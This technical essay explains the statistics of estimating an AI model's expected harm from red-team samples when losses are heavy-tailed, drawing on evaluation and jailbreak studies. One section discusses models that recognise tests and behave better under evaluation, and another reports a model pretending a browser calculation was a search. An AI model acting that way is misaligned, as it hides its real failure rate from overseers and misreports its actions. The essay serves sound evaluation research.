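# Estimating a deployed model's expected harm from red-team samples when losses are heavy-tailed

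## Background: losses, averages and heavy tails

Red-teaming an AI model means trying to make it produce harmful output, usually before its developer releases it. Testers write or generate prompts, such as requests for malware or fake news, and sample the model's answers. A person or another program then judges how harmful each answer is. Developers and regulators use the results when they decide whether to release a model and under what restrictions. That decision depends on the average harm the model will cause per use once the public has it, and on how bad the worst cases will be. Red-team results don't directly measure either quantity. Estimating them from the results is a statistical problem that insurers and banks have long faced in lines of business where a few huge losses can outweigh all the others combined.

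### What a red-team evaluation produces

The major laboratories red-team their models in much the same way. As Kaur (2026) describes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a developer assembles a set of adversarial prompts, scores the model's responses for harmfulness, and compares the scores with those of earlier versions or with a fixed threshold. The developer then publishes the results, often in a system card (the technical document released with a model), as evidence that the model is safe enough to deploy.

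Red-teaming papers usually report an attack success rate, the proportion of attempts that an evaluator judges successful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 (86.8%) reported this rate, while only 21 (27.6%) reported harm scores, which grade each output. Some judges grade from 1 to 5 and others from 0 to 10. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge that returns 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. A cutoff like this converts each grade to a yes or no, so the results can be reported as a rate.

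The measured rate of successful attacks depends on the judge. Wan and colleagues ran the automated attack GCG on two Llama models, using the 520 harmful requests in the public collection AdvBench, and had eight automated evaluators and one human annotator judge the same answers. The human counted 4.2% of one model's answers and 5.0% of the other's as successful attacks. The evaluators' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. For one of the evaluators that grade answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% when only the top grade counted.

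Laboratories also report frequencies. In its 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the model responded badly to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors did. This doesn't measure how much harm any one of those bad responses would cause.

### Loss, expected harm and the sample average

The *loss* from a use of the model is the harm it causes, measured in a unit that can be summed, such as dollars, injuries or hours of outage. It is zero for most uses and never negative here, so benefits must be counted separately. A harm score is different from a loss because a judge can give the top grade to both an insulting joke and a working exploit, even though nobody would pay the same amount to avoid each.

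The *deployment distribution* is the mix of queries and situations that arise in real use. *Expected harm* is the mean loss per use under that distribution. The *sample average*, which an evaluator can compute, is the sum of the observed losses divided by their number.

Suppose that a coding assistant breaks something small in 1 use out of 100, at a cost of $10 to repair, and in 1 use out of 1,000,000 it wipes a company's production database, at a cost of $1,000,000. All other uses cost nothing. The expected harm is then

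0.01 × $10 + 0.000001 × $1,000,000 = $0.10 + $1.00 = $1.10 per use.

An evaluator who samples 1,000 uses will probably see about ten small breakages and no lost database. The sample average is then about $0.10, an eleventh of the true average of $1.10. About one such sample in a thousand includes a lost database, which raises its average to roughly $1,000, about 900 times too high. A sample of this size therefore almost never has an average near $1.10. The failure rate is about 1% however much the lost database costs.

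The example also assumes that the evaluator samples uses in the proportions in which they will occur, but red-team prompts are adversarial by design. If a kind of request that makes up 1% of real traffic fills the whole test set, the sample average estimates the mean loss for that kind of request, which is often much larger than the mean loss across all traffic. According to Kaur, any inference from test to deployment needs representative inputs, a sample large enough to separate a real difference from noise, and robustness that extends beyond the specific prompts tested.

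### The law of large numbers

Evaluators have reason to trust averages because of the law of large numbers. Write X₁, X₂, and so on for the losses in successive sampled uses, and E[X] for the expected harm. Then, with probability 1,

(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) / n → E[X] as n → ∞.

By the law of large numbers, the sample average gets close to the expected harm and stays close as the sample grows, provided that the draws are independent and come from one distribution, and that the mean E[X] is finite. The condition on the draws means that one loss does not make the next more likely and that the mix of uses does not shift during the test.

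The second requirement, a finite mean, is necessary, though it is easy to overlook because the means people meet in everyday life are all finite. The lecture notes *Strong law of large numbers*, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, contain a proof that the sample average converges to a finite limit if and only if the mean is finite. Losses are never negative, so if their mean is infinite, the sample average grows without limit. To see why, suppose we count every loss above a ceiling C as C. The average of these capped losses converges to their mean, and the real average is never smaller than the capped one. If the true mean is infinite, raising C makes the capped mean as large as we like, so the real average eventually exceeds any number.

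Where the law does hold, it comes without a timetable. No loss in the database example exceeds $1,000,000, so the mean is plainly finite and the sample average does converge. The evaluator would still need something like 100 million sampled uses to get within 10% of $1.10 about two times in three. (A rate of convergence that covers a whole family of possible loss distributions at once takes a stronger condition, uniform integrability.)

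### Heavy tails and the Pareto distribution

The AI Safety Book's *Tail Events and Black Swans* contrasts shark attacks with forest fires. A shark cannot usually attack many people at once, so even the deadliest attacks make up a small share of all shark casualties, and the total depends mostly on the number of attacks. Fire spreads from tree to tree, so a few of the largest fires may account for most of the forest destroyed, and a guess at the size of the next one can be wrong by orders of magnitude. Some AI failures resemble shark attacks, such as a rude reply that upsets the person who reads it. Others could plausibly behave like fires, such as a security flaw in generated code that thousands of companies then copy.

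A distribution of losses is *heavy-tailed*, in the sense used here, when the probability of an extreme loss falls roughly as a power of its size. The simplest case is the Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α, for x ≥ θ.

Here θ is the smallest possible loss and α is the *tail index*. Doubling x divides the probability of exceeding it by 2^α. This factor is eight when α = 3 but only two when α = 1, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. Since most uses of a model cause no loss, a Pareto distribution is a candidate for *severity*, the size of the loss when a failure causes harm. The mean loss per use is the mean severity multiplied by the probability of such a failure. If the mean severity is infinite, so is the mean loss per use, however small that probability.

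The mean of a Pareto loss takes one step to find. For any quantity that is never negative, the mean equals the area under the curve P(X > x). Between 0 and θ the curve stays at 1, which contributes an area of θ. Beyond θ the area is θ/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. Adding the two pieces gives

E[X] = αθ/(α − 1), for α > 1.

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the variance as αθ²/((α − 1)²(α − 2)), which applies only for α > 2. The table covers four cases, and its fourth column shows the share of the mean that comes from the worst 1% of losses. For a Pareto distribution, this share is 0.01^(1 − 1/α).

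| α | Mean | Variance | Share of the mean from the worst 1% of losses | Chance of a loss above 1,000θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5θ | 0.75θ² | 5% | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1.5 | 3θ | infinite | 22% | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1.1 | 11θ | infinite | 66% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.9 | infinite | infinite | undefined | 1 in 500 |

The mean is finite only when α is above 1, and the variance only when α is above 2. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) states the general rule that the nth moment (the mean of Xⁿ) is infinite exactly when α ≤ n.

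Between the thresholds, for example at α = 1.5, the sample average still converges to 3θ by the law of large numbers. The usual error bar, however, is no longer valid, because the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n, and the true standard deviation is infinite. Any sample will give a finite standard deviation to put into that formula, but the result is meaningless as a guide to the error.

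Near α = 1 the sample average also tends to be too low. At α = 1.1, half of all losses are below 1.9θ, and 93% are below the mean of 11θ. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) reports a simulation with samples of 100 and 1,000 draws at α = 1.2, where the true mean is 6θ. The sample average tended to understate that mean. It is still unbiased, because a few samples contain a huge loss and overshoot by enough to balance the rest, but an evaluator has only one sample, and its average is probably too low. Estimating α and then calculating the mean from the formula did better in the simulation. However, the simulated losses were Pareto, and an evaluator cannot assume that losses from a model's failures are.

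When α is below 1, the mean is infinite, so the sample average has no finite number to converge to. Real losses are finite, and capping them makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on the cap. At α = 0.9, counting every loss above 1,000θ as 1,000θ gives a mean of about 11θ. A cap at a million θ gives 31θ, and one at a billion θ gives 70θ. At α = 1.1, the same three caps give 6.0θ, 8.5θ and 9.7θ, which approach the uncapped mean of 11θ. An evaluator who has seen no loss above 1,000θ will find these two cases hard to tell apart. Chen and Wang point out that sample averages are always finite, so a finite average cannot rule out an infinite mean. They also collect estimates of α for real losses, some below 1 and some above.

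### Value at risk and expected shortfall

The mean is sometimes the wrong thing to ask for. A company that could absorb a million $1 losses but would not survive one loss of $1,000,000 needs to know about the tail separately. Two measures from finance do this job. In the definitions that Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, use, with losses counted as positive numbers and q for the chosen level (0.99, say),

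VaR_q(X) = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ q,

ES_q(X) = (1/(1 − q)) × ∫ VaR_u(X) du, with u running from q to 1.

*Value at risk* (VaR) at level q is the loss that only a fraction 1 − q of cases exceed. *Expected shortfall* (ES), also called CVaR or TVaR, is the mean loss in that worst fraction of cases. The level may be chosen freely or set by regulation. For example, rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) require banks to compute ES at the 97.5th percentile, which is the mean of the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

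Take ten losses, in thousands of dollars: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 12 and 80. They add up to 100, so the sample average is 10. At q = 0.8, the VaR is the smallest value that at least eight of the ten losses do not exceed, which is 4. For the ES, Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, give a recipe that needs no integral: sort the losses, keep the worst 20%, and average them. The worst two are 12 and 80, and the ES is 46. (Acerbi and Tasche define VaR slightly differently, as the smallest loss *within* the worst 20%, which would be 12. Gaps between the losses in a short list cause the discrepancy, and the ES is 46 on either definition.)

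Replacing the 80 with 800 raises the sample average from 10 to 82 and the ES from 46 to 406, but the VaR is still 4. Acerbi and Tasche criticize VaR because it does not depend on how serious the losses beyond the threshold are. That is a bad property for a model whose rare failures might be catastrophic, and it is the main reason to prefer ES. The drawback of ES is that it can depend heavily on very few observations. In this example, the worst 20% contains only two, and one of them determines nearly the whole ES.

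### From thousands of tests to billions of uses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries will almost certainly not appear in a test of that size. Angell and colleagues calculate that it will occur about once a day in a deployment that handles a million queries a day. Jones and colleagues add that the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to elicit the bad behaviour. If severity is also heavy-tailed, most of the expected harm may come from uses so rare that no tester has sampled one. The question is under what conditions an evaluator with a few thousand scored outputs can estimate the expected harm of billions of uses, and how wrong the estimate could be.

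## Defining the loss and drawing a sample that represents deployment

Before doing any statistics, an evaluator chooses how to score each output and where to get the outputs. If the sample average converges, it converges to the mean score over that source. This mean is the expected harm only if the scores are losses and the source resembles deployment.

### Harm scores and losses

A harm score between 0 and 1 always has a finite mean and a standard deviation of at most 0.5, and the average of independent scores always converges to the mean score. But two models can have the same mean score and very different expected harm.

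Suppose that two models each fail on 2% of outputs, and that a judge gives every failure a 1 and everything else a 0. Every failure of model A costs $100. Failures of model B also cost $100, except that one in 1,000 costs $10 million. Both mean scores are 0.02. The expected harm per use is

Model A: 0.02 × $100 = $2

Model B: 0.02 × (0.999 × $100 + 0.001 × $10,000,000) ≈ $202.

The $10 million failure occurs about once in 50,000 outputs. An evaluator who scores 5,000 outputs from model B will see about 100 failures, and nine times out of ten all of them will be cheap. Even when an expensive failure does appear, the judge records it as a 1, like the others. Scoring more outputs gives a more precise estimate of the 2% failure rate but doesn't help distinguish the two models.

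A finer scale helps less than one might hope. Expected harm equals the sum, over all grades, of the probability of the grade times the mean loss of outputs with that grade. Red-teaming estimates the probabilities. The mean losses have to come from somewhere else, and the top grade is the awkward one, because it covers everything from quite bad to catastrophic. (A scale with a ceiling also distorts estimates of how heavy the tail is.)

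It is also often unclear what a grade measures. Judges tend to mix up whether the model did what the request asked and whether the output could cause harm, two questions that Wan and colleagues separate. In one of their examples, a model asked for fake news writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack, though a human might well decide that it could not hurt anyone. Only five of the 76 papers they reviewed developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Expected harm depends on the consequences of an output, so even an accurate judge of compliance measures the wrong thing.

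Judges also make plain mistakes, and for rare failures these can swamp the signal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected measured rate as

measured rate = (true positive rate × true rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − true rate)).

If a failure occurs in 1 of 10,000 outputs, and a judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, the measured failure rate is about 1%, a hundred times too high. About 99 of every 100 flagged outputs are false alarms. A larger sample shrinks the error bar but doesn't correct the bias. Checking the flagged outputs by hand removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures the judge missed.

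### Failure, harm and severity

Since a score cannot stand in for a loss, it makes sense to split the loss into parts and look for evidence on each. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use the identity

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × mean severity.

The proof takes two steps. The loss is zero unless there is harm, so the expected loss is P(harm) times the mean loss when harm occurs. If harm never occurs without a failure, P(harm) is P(failure) × P(harm given failure). Srivastava and Sah also assume that the failure probability doesn't depend on how much of the process is automated. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) drops this assumption by conditioning every factor on the whole configured system, meaning the model with its prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards.

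Each factor needs different evidence. For P(failure), Srivastava asks for failure counts under a stated operating distribution. Estimating P(harm given failure) requires provoking failures and observing whether the safeguards prevent harm. Estimating mean severity requires data on consequences, such as repair bills, insurance claims or hours of outage. A typical red-team evaluation supplies a failure count from a distribution chosen to produce failures, and little or no evidence about the other two factors.

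It is easy to read too much into a small test of a safeguard. In a hypothetical case from Srivastava, harm follows 12 of 40 failures with the safeguard off and 1 of 80 with it on. The raw rates are 30% and 1.25%, an apparent 24-fold improvement. But dividing the upper confidence bound on the rate with the safeguard by the lower bound on the rate without it gives 0.41, so the data firmly support only a reduction of about 59%.

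When the three factors are multiplied, the mean severity has to come from the harms that remain after the safeguards have acted, because the failures that get past a safeguard may be much worse on average than the failures that went in. Suppose model B gets an approval step that stops 90% of its failures. If the step stops cheap and expensive failures equally often, expected harm falls from $202 to about $20. But if reviewers catch only familiar, cheap failures and approve the unfamiliar, expensive one, expected harm is still about $200.

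Srivastava and Sah apply their identity to the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a configuration error reactivated old code. They set the probability of harm given failure at 0.9 and the maximum exposure at $500 million, then solve for a failure probability of about 0.98. This step doesn't work, because the identity applies to the mean loss and $440 million is a single realized loss. A firm whose software releases failed only once in 1,000 times could have had the same loss.

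Some harm involves no failure at all. An assistant might correctly apply a company's rule for cancelling unpaid policies, and leave a sick customer uninsured. Srivastava gives such intended behaviour its own term, the probability of the harmful behaviour times its mean severity, and gives misuse another:

P(attempt) × P(success given attempt) × mean severity given success.

The probability of an attempt changes over time, since people try more when they hear that something works. The total expected loss is the sum of the expected losses from each route, whether or not the routes are independent, as long as no loss is counted under two routes. If the routes overlap by an unknown amount, the sum is an upper bound on the total. An evaluator who counts only failures is estimating the expected loss from only one route, and the total could be much larger.

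### What an attack success rate estimates

Red teams look for failures and mostly keep the prompts that cause them. The resulting sample is useful for showing that a failure is possible, but it provides very little evidence of how often users will encounter it.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate estimates some population quantity, and that researchers have to state that quantity before comparing two rates. This means specifying a distribution of harmful goals, the conditions under which the attacker works, and a criterion for success. Two rates are comparable if the quantities they estimate are comparable and the measurements are valid. Chouldechova and colleagues show that published comparisons often don't meet these conditions.

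One paper reported an 89% success rate for its own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for the rival attack GCG. The experimenters took one output per prompt for GCG, but for their own attack they sampled 392 outputs per prompt, across 49 settings of the model, and had a scoring model pick the best one. A prompt that draws a harmful output 1% of the time has a 98% chance of drawing at least one in 392 attempts. The two percentages therefore measure different things, and the gap between them doesn't show which attack is better.

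This matters even more for expected harm than for ranking attacks. Imagine one model that fails 1% of the time on every prompt, and another that always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. In single attempts both fail 1% of the time. If success means at least one failure in 392 attempts, the rates are 98% and 1%. Expected harm depends on the mean failure probability per use, which is the same for both if their failures are equally severe. (Determined users do retry, of course. But each retry is another use and belongs in the denominator.)

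Chouldechova and colleagues also tested plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak (a prompt trick for getting around refusals). They sampled 50 answers to each request from a Llama 2 model at a high temperature, which makes outputs more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, with a somewhat different judge. Much of the success credited to jailbreaks may therefore come from repeated sampling.

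A high success rate is weak evidence of danger when many of the prompts are not clearly forbidden. One of the 160 supposedly forbidden requests in that earlier study asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the study's ten requests about political activities and found that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be fine.

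Kaur compared the prompts in two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. On a standard measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 among themselves and 0.057 against the real queries. The real queries were mostly ordinary, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the benchmarks resemble the queries of real attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' queries.

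### Reweighting the test to match deployment

If the test oversamples some kinds of query by a known factor, an evaluator can correct for it. Write P(x) for the probability of query x in deployment, Q(x) for its probability in the test, and L(x) for the mean loss it causes. Then

expected harm = Σ P(x) L(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × L(x).

The right-hand side is a mean under the test distribution, so the evaluator estimates it by multiplying each observed loss by its weight, w = P(x)/Q(x), and averaging the results. This is called importance sampling.

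For example, suppose hostile requests make up 1% of deployment and 90% of the test, and ordinary requests make up the rest of each. Hostile requests cause a mean loss of $50 and ordinary ones $0.10. The raw test average is about $45. Weighting hostile requests by 0.01/0.9 ≈ 0.011 and ordinary ones by 0.99/0.1 = 9.9 gives an average of $0.50 + $0.10 = $0.60, the true expected harm.

The method works only if the test gives some probability to every kind of query that could cause a loss in deployment. If Q(x) is zero, the query never appears in the sample, so reweighting cannot account for it. If the red team in the example had sent only hostile requests, the reweighted estimate would have been $0.50 whether ordinary requests cost $0.10 or $10,000 each. Kaur makes the same point about tests that find no failures. Such a test bounds the failure rate under the test distribution, but it does not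 bound the rate in deployment without an assumption linking the test to deployment, because all the failures could be in a region that the test almost never samples.

Coverage in principle is not enough, because a region that the test visits rarely gets a huge weight. Say that some feature of a query, such as its length, follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 in deployment and mean 1/3 in the test. The weight at length x is then e^(2x)/3, and under the test distribution

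P(w > t) = (1/(3t))^1.5, for t ≥ 1/3.

The weights follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, so their variance is infinite even though neither distribution of lengths has a heavy tail. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) simulated two exponential distributions whose scales differ by this same factor of three, and the plain reweighted estimate still made big jumps after 100,000 draws.

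Their remedy is to fit a Pareto-type tail to the largest weights and replace those weights with smoothed values, which steadies the estimate but adds some bias. They advise against trusting the estimate when the fitted shape parameter k, which is 1/α, is above 0.7, that is, when α is below about 1.4. They also recommend checking the tail of the weight multiplied by the quantity of interest. This second check is the more important one for expected harm, because a large loss in a rarely tested region is multiplied by a large weight.

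How many draws does reweighting take? Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions the answer is roughly e^D. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the mean of log w under the deployment distribution. It grows quickly with the number of ways in which the two distributions differ. Suppose that queries have independent yes-or-no features, each present in half of the test queries and a tenth of the deployment queries. Each feature adds 0.37 to D. Twenty such features call for about 1,600 draws, and fifty for about 100 million. (These are orders of magnitude. The theorem pins down the logarithm of the sample size much better than the size itself.)

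To estimate the probability of a rare failure, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace the deployment distribution in D with the distribution of deployment cases in which the failure occurs. The best test distribution therefore resembles the distribution of failures users will encounter. A red team's collection might be close to that, but we would have to know the deployment failures to check.

A more basic obstacle is that nobody knows P(x) for a particular piece of text. An evaluator can instead sort queries into categories, estimate each category's share of real traffic, and weight the results by that share. This assumes that the test prompts within a category resemble the real ones, which is doubtful when a red team wrote the test prompts to cause failures. Probabilities are available for outputs, however, because a language model assigns a probability to everything it writes. *Amplify, Locate,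 Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a correction that uses these probabilities. The evaluator samples from a version of the model altered to fail more often, then reweights the failures by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. This method has its own coverage problem, since any batch of practical size can miss failures that the altered model rarely writes.

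### Sampling from real traffic

An alternative is to start with representative queries, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. The share of these replies that are bad is a direct forecast of the rate of bad replies after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

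Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts was right 54% of the time on the same categories, which is close to chance and about what one should expect from a sample chosen to be unrepresentative. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for cases where the model used the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulated environment had been perfect.

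These are rates of misbehaviour, which still have to be converted into losses. The ChatGPT data also left out business accounts, the API, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. Some of the largest losses seem likely to come from that traffic, where a model can touch a company's systems. Even 1 million simulated conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million, so Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to produce failures and correcting for this afterwards. That correction again uses weights, which can be heavy-tailed.

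Outside researchers usually have no access to a company's traffic. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That increase seems tolerable for ordinary chat, but the result may not carry over to agents.

### Repeated outputs and effective sample size

The form of the law of large numbers given earlier also assumes independent draws. Red-team samples usually break this assumption because testers sample many outputs from each prompt, and outputs from the same prompt resemble each other.

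Suppose there are k prompts with m outputs each, that any two scores from the same prompt have correlation ρ, and that scores from different prompts are uncorrelated. Each output then has m − 1 siblings that partly repeat it. This multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, a factor known as the design effect. The number of independent outputs that would carry the same information, the *effective sample size*, is

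n_eff = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 100 prompts, 100 outputs each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 50.5, so 10,000 outputs carry about as much information as 198 independent ones. An error bar computed as if all 10,000 were independent is about seven times too narrow.

| Outputs per prompt (100 prompts, ρ = 0.5) | Total outputs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
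| 100 | 10,000 | 198 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 200 |

Nearly all the benefit of sampling multiple outputs per prompt comes from the first ten. After that, estimating the average more precisely requires more prompts.

For yes-or-no failures, ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. It is 1 if the model either always fails or never fails on each prompt. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured ρ for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem for each of two prompt wordings. The values ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744, and about 80% of problems had the same outcome on all five runs. These were coding tasks run at a low temperature, so the numbers may not transfer to harmful requests.

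The evidence on harmful requests supports the same conclusion, though. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 of them to four small models, 20 times each with different temperatures and random seeds. The verdict changed at least once for only 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. Larsen concludes that one output per prompt is too few, and a tester who wants to know whether a particular prompt can produce a harmful answer does have to sample it repeatedly. But to estimate the average over all prompts, a tester with a fixed number of outputs does better to use them on new prompts, provided that these take little effort to write.

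The same arithmetic applies to repeated ratings from a judge model. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between one model's repeated ratings of the same item, which made ten ratings worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The repeated ratings mostly reproduce the first, including its errors.

Prompts cluster too, because testers often write them from a few templates. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a within-template correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal one. Standard corrections exist, but according to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), they also give overly narrow error bars when there are few clusters, and some benchmarks draw on only two to ten sources.

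Published results often omit the information readers need to correct them. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and for four prompts the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. This gives a rate per prompt, but users receive individual responses, and Anthropic did not publish enough information to calculate the rate per response, out of 1,640.

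All of this applies to scores and failure counts. If losses have a tail index below 2, their variance is infinite, the correlation between them is undefined, and the formula for n_eff doesn't apply. Clustering still makes the estimate less reliable, but no simple factor corrects for it.

### Failures that users share

Failures in deployment also come in clusters. When someone posts a prompt online that gets past a model's safeguards, thousands of people can copy it the same day. One bad software update can make every copy of an agent fail at once.

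Even when failures cluster, the expected total loss is the sum of the expected losses from each use. In a deployment with a million uses a day, a one-in-a-million failure might occur about once a day, or in bursts of 1,000 about every 1,000 days. The long-run mean is the same in both cases, but with bursts, a month of monitoring will almost certainly find no failures. The worst days will also have about 1,000 failures instead of a handful, which matters for any measure of the tail.

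Copying also changes the deployment distribution. Suppose that a prompt causes $1,000 of harm each time someone uses it. If it accounts for one use in a billion, it adds $0.000001 to the expected harm per use. Once it has spread to one use in 10,000, it adds $0.10. This increase would not have been predictable from a sample of last month's traffic or from weights calculated from it. A red team that had found the prompt in advance would have been more useful than either.

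Safeguards can also share a weakness. If one filter misses 10% of failures and another misses 20%, and their misses are independent, 2% of failures get past both. Srivastava notes that without evidence on whether the misses are independent, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 10%.

### Models that recognize a test

The loss from a query may depend on whether the model classifies the situation as a test, as well as on the query and the system. If the model behaves better in situations it classifies as tests, the test average converges to the mean loss *under test conditions* rather than in deployment. Reweighting cannot fix this, because the loss L(x) for the same query differs between testing and deployment.

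Models can distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real traffic. Much of this difference seems to have come from crude cues, such as exam-style questions. Without being asked, the model also reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of alignment evaluations (tests of whether it pursues aims its developers did not intend), compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

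How much this changes behaviour is less certain, but the bias could be large. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time when it believes a situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 99% of evaluations and 5.38% of real uses, the measured failure rate is 0.02% and the real one is 1.9%, about 95 times higher. No model is known to be this consistent, but the test data would not reveal the error, and a larger test would only make the wrong figure look more precise. Kaur argues that if the model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is under test, that policy caps the information that all the trials together can carry about the model's safety.

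Simulated deployments do much better here. On all three measures that Williams and colleagues used, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. This is a strong reason to build tests from real conversations, even for evaluators who then skew the sample toward dangerous ones. However, the skewing could let the model recognize the test if the dangerous conversations look unlike anything a real user would write.

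## When the average of sampled losses converges to expected harm

If an evaluator has real losses from independent, representative uses, their average converges to expected harm as long as the losses also meet a condition on their size. When every loss comes from one fixed distribution, a finite mean is enough. A stronger condition, uniform integrability, matters when the evaluator wants one sample size that works for every distribution the model might have. It is also the standard assumption when the distribution changes during sampling.

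### One fixed distribution

The textbook chapter *Laws of Large Numbers* recounts how mathematicians weakened the law's requirements in stages. Borel's version requires a finite fourth moment (the mean of X⁴), so it covers a Pareto loss only if α is above 4. Kolmogorov's requires only a finite mean, so it covers any Pareto loss with α above 1. In 1981 Etemadi showed that the same condition is enough even if the draws are independent only in pairs.

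Etemadi's proof trims the losses by replacing the ith loss with zero whenever it exceeds i. The expected number of replacements is P(X > 1) + P(X > 2) + …, which is at most E[X]. If E[X] is finite, only finitely many replacements occur, so they don't affect the long-run average. A variance argument then shows that the average of the trimmed losses converges along sample sizes that grow geometrically. Because losses are never negative, the average cannot change much between one of those sizes and the next.

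When the mean loss is infinite, the probabilities that the nth loss exceeds n add up to infinity, so losses larger than the number of uses so far keep occurring forever. The average can still grow slowly enough to look as if it is converging. In the St Petersburg game, an example in *Strong law of large numbers*, the loss is $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible loss contributes $1 to the mean, so the mean is infinite. The average of n losses is typically about log₂ n dollars, or roughly $10 after 1,000 uses and $20 after 1,000,000. An evaluator who doubled the sample from 1,000 to 2,000 would typically see the average rise by about $1 and could easily attribute that to noise.

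Uniform integrability concerns the part of the mean that comes from losses above a threshold m. This part is written E[X; X > m] and is calculated by counting all other losses as zero. In the lost-database example, where expected harm was $1.10 per use, E[X; X > $100] is $1.00 and E[X; X > $1,000,000] is zero. For any single distribution with a finite mean, E[X; X > m] approaches zero as m grows, because the part of the mean that comes from losses up to m approaches E[X]. Uniform integrability of a single distribution requires only this convergence to zero, so it is equivalent to having a finite mean.

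### A family with no common sample size

In practice, the evaluator doesn't know which distribution applies. Imagine a model that causes a loss of 1/τ dollars with probability τ, and otherwise no loss. Then

E[X] = τ × (1/τ) + (1 − τ) × 0 = 1, for every τ.

For any particular τ, the sample average converges to $1. But take τ = 0.000001 and 10,000 sampled uses. The probability that every observed loss is zero is

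(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.99.

In the other 1% of samples, at least one $1,000,000 loss occurs and the average is at least $100, so the average cannot be near $1.

| τ | Loss when it occurs | Expected harm | E[X; X > $1,000] | Chance that 10,000 draws are all zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $100 | $1 | $0 | practically none |
| 0.0001 | $10,000 | $1 | $1 | 37% |
| 0.000001 | $1,000,000 | $1 | $1 | 99% |
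| 0.00000001 | $100,000,000 | $1 | $1 | 99.99% |

For any one value of τ, a large enough sample is likely to give an accurate average, but no sample size works for every τ. Whatever n the evaluator picks, if a model has τ = 1/(100n), then 99% of the time every loss in the sample is zero. The averages would be no more accurate if the evaluator knew in advance that expected harm was exactly $1 under every candidate.

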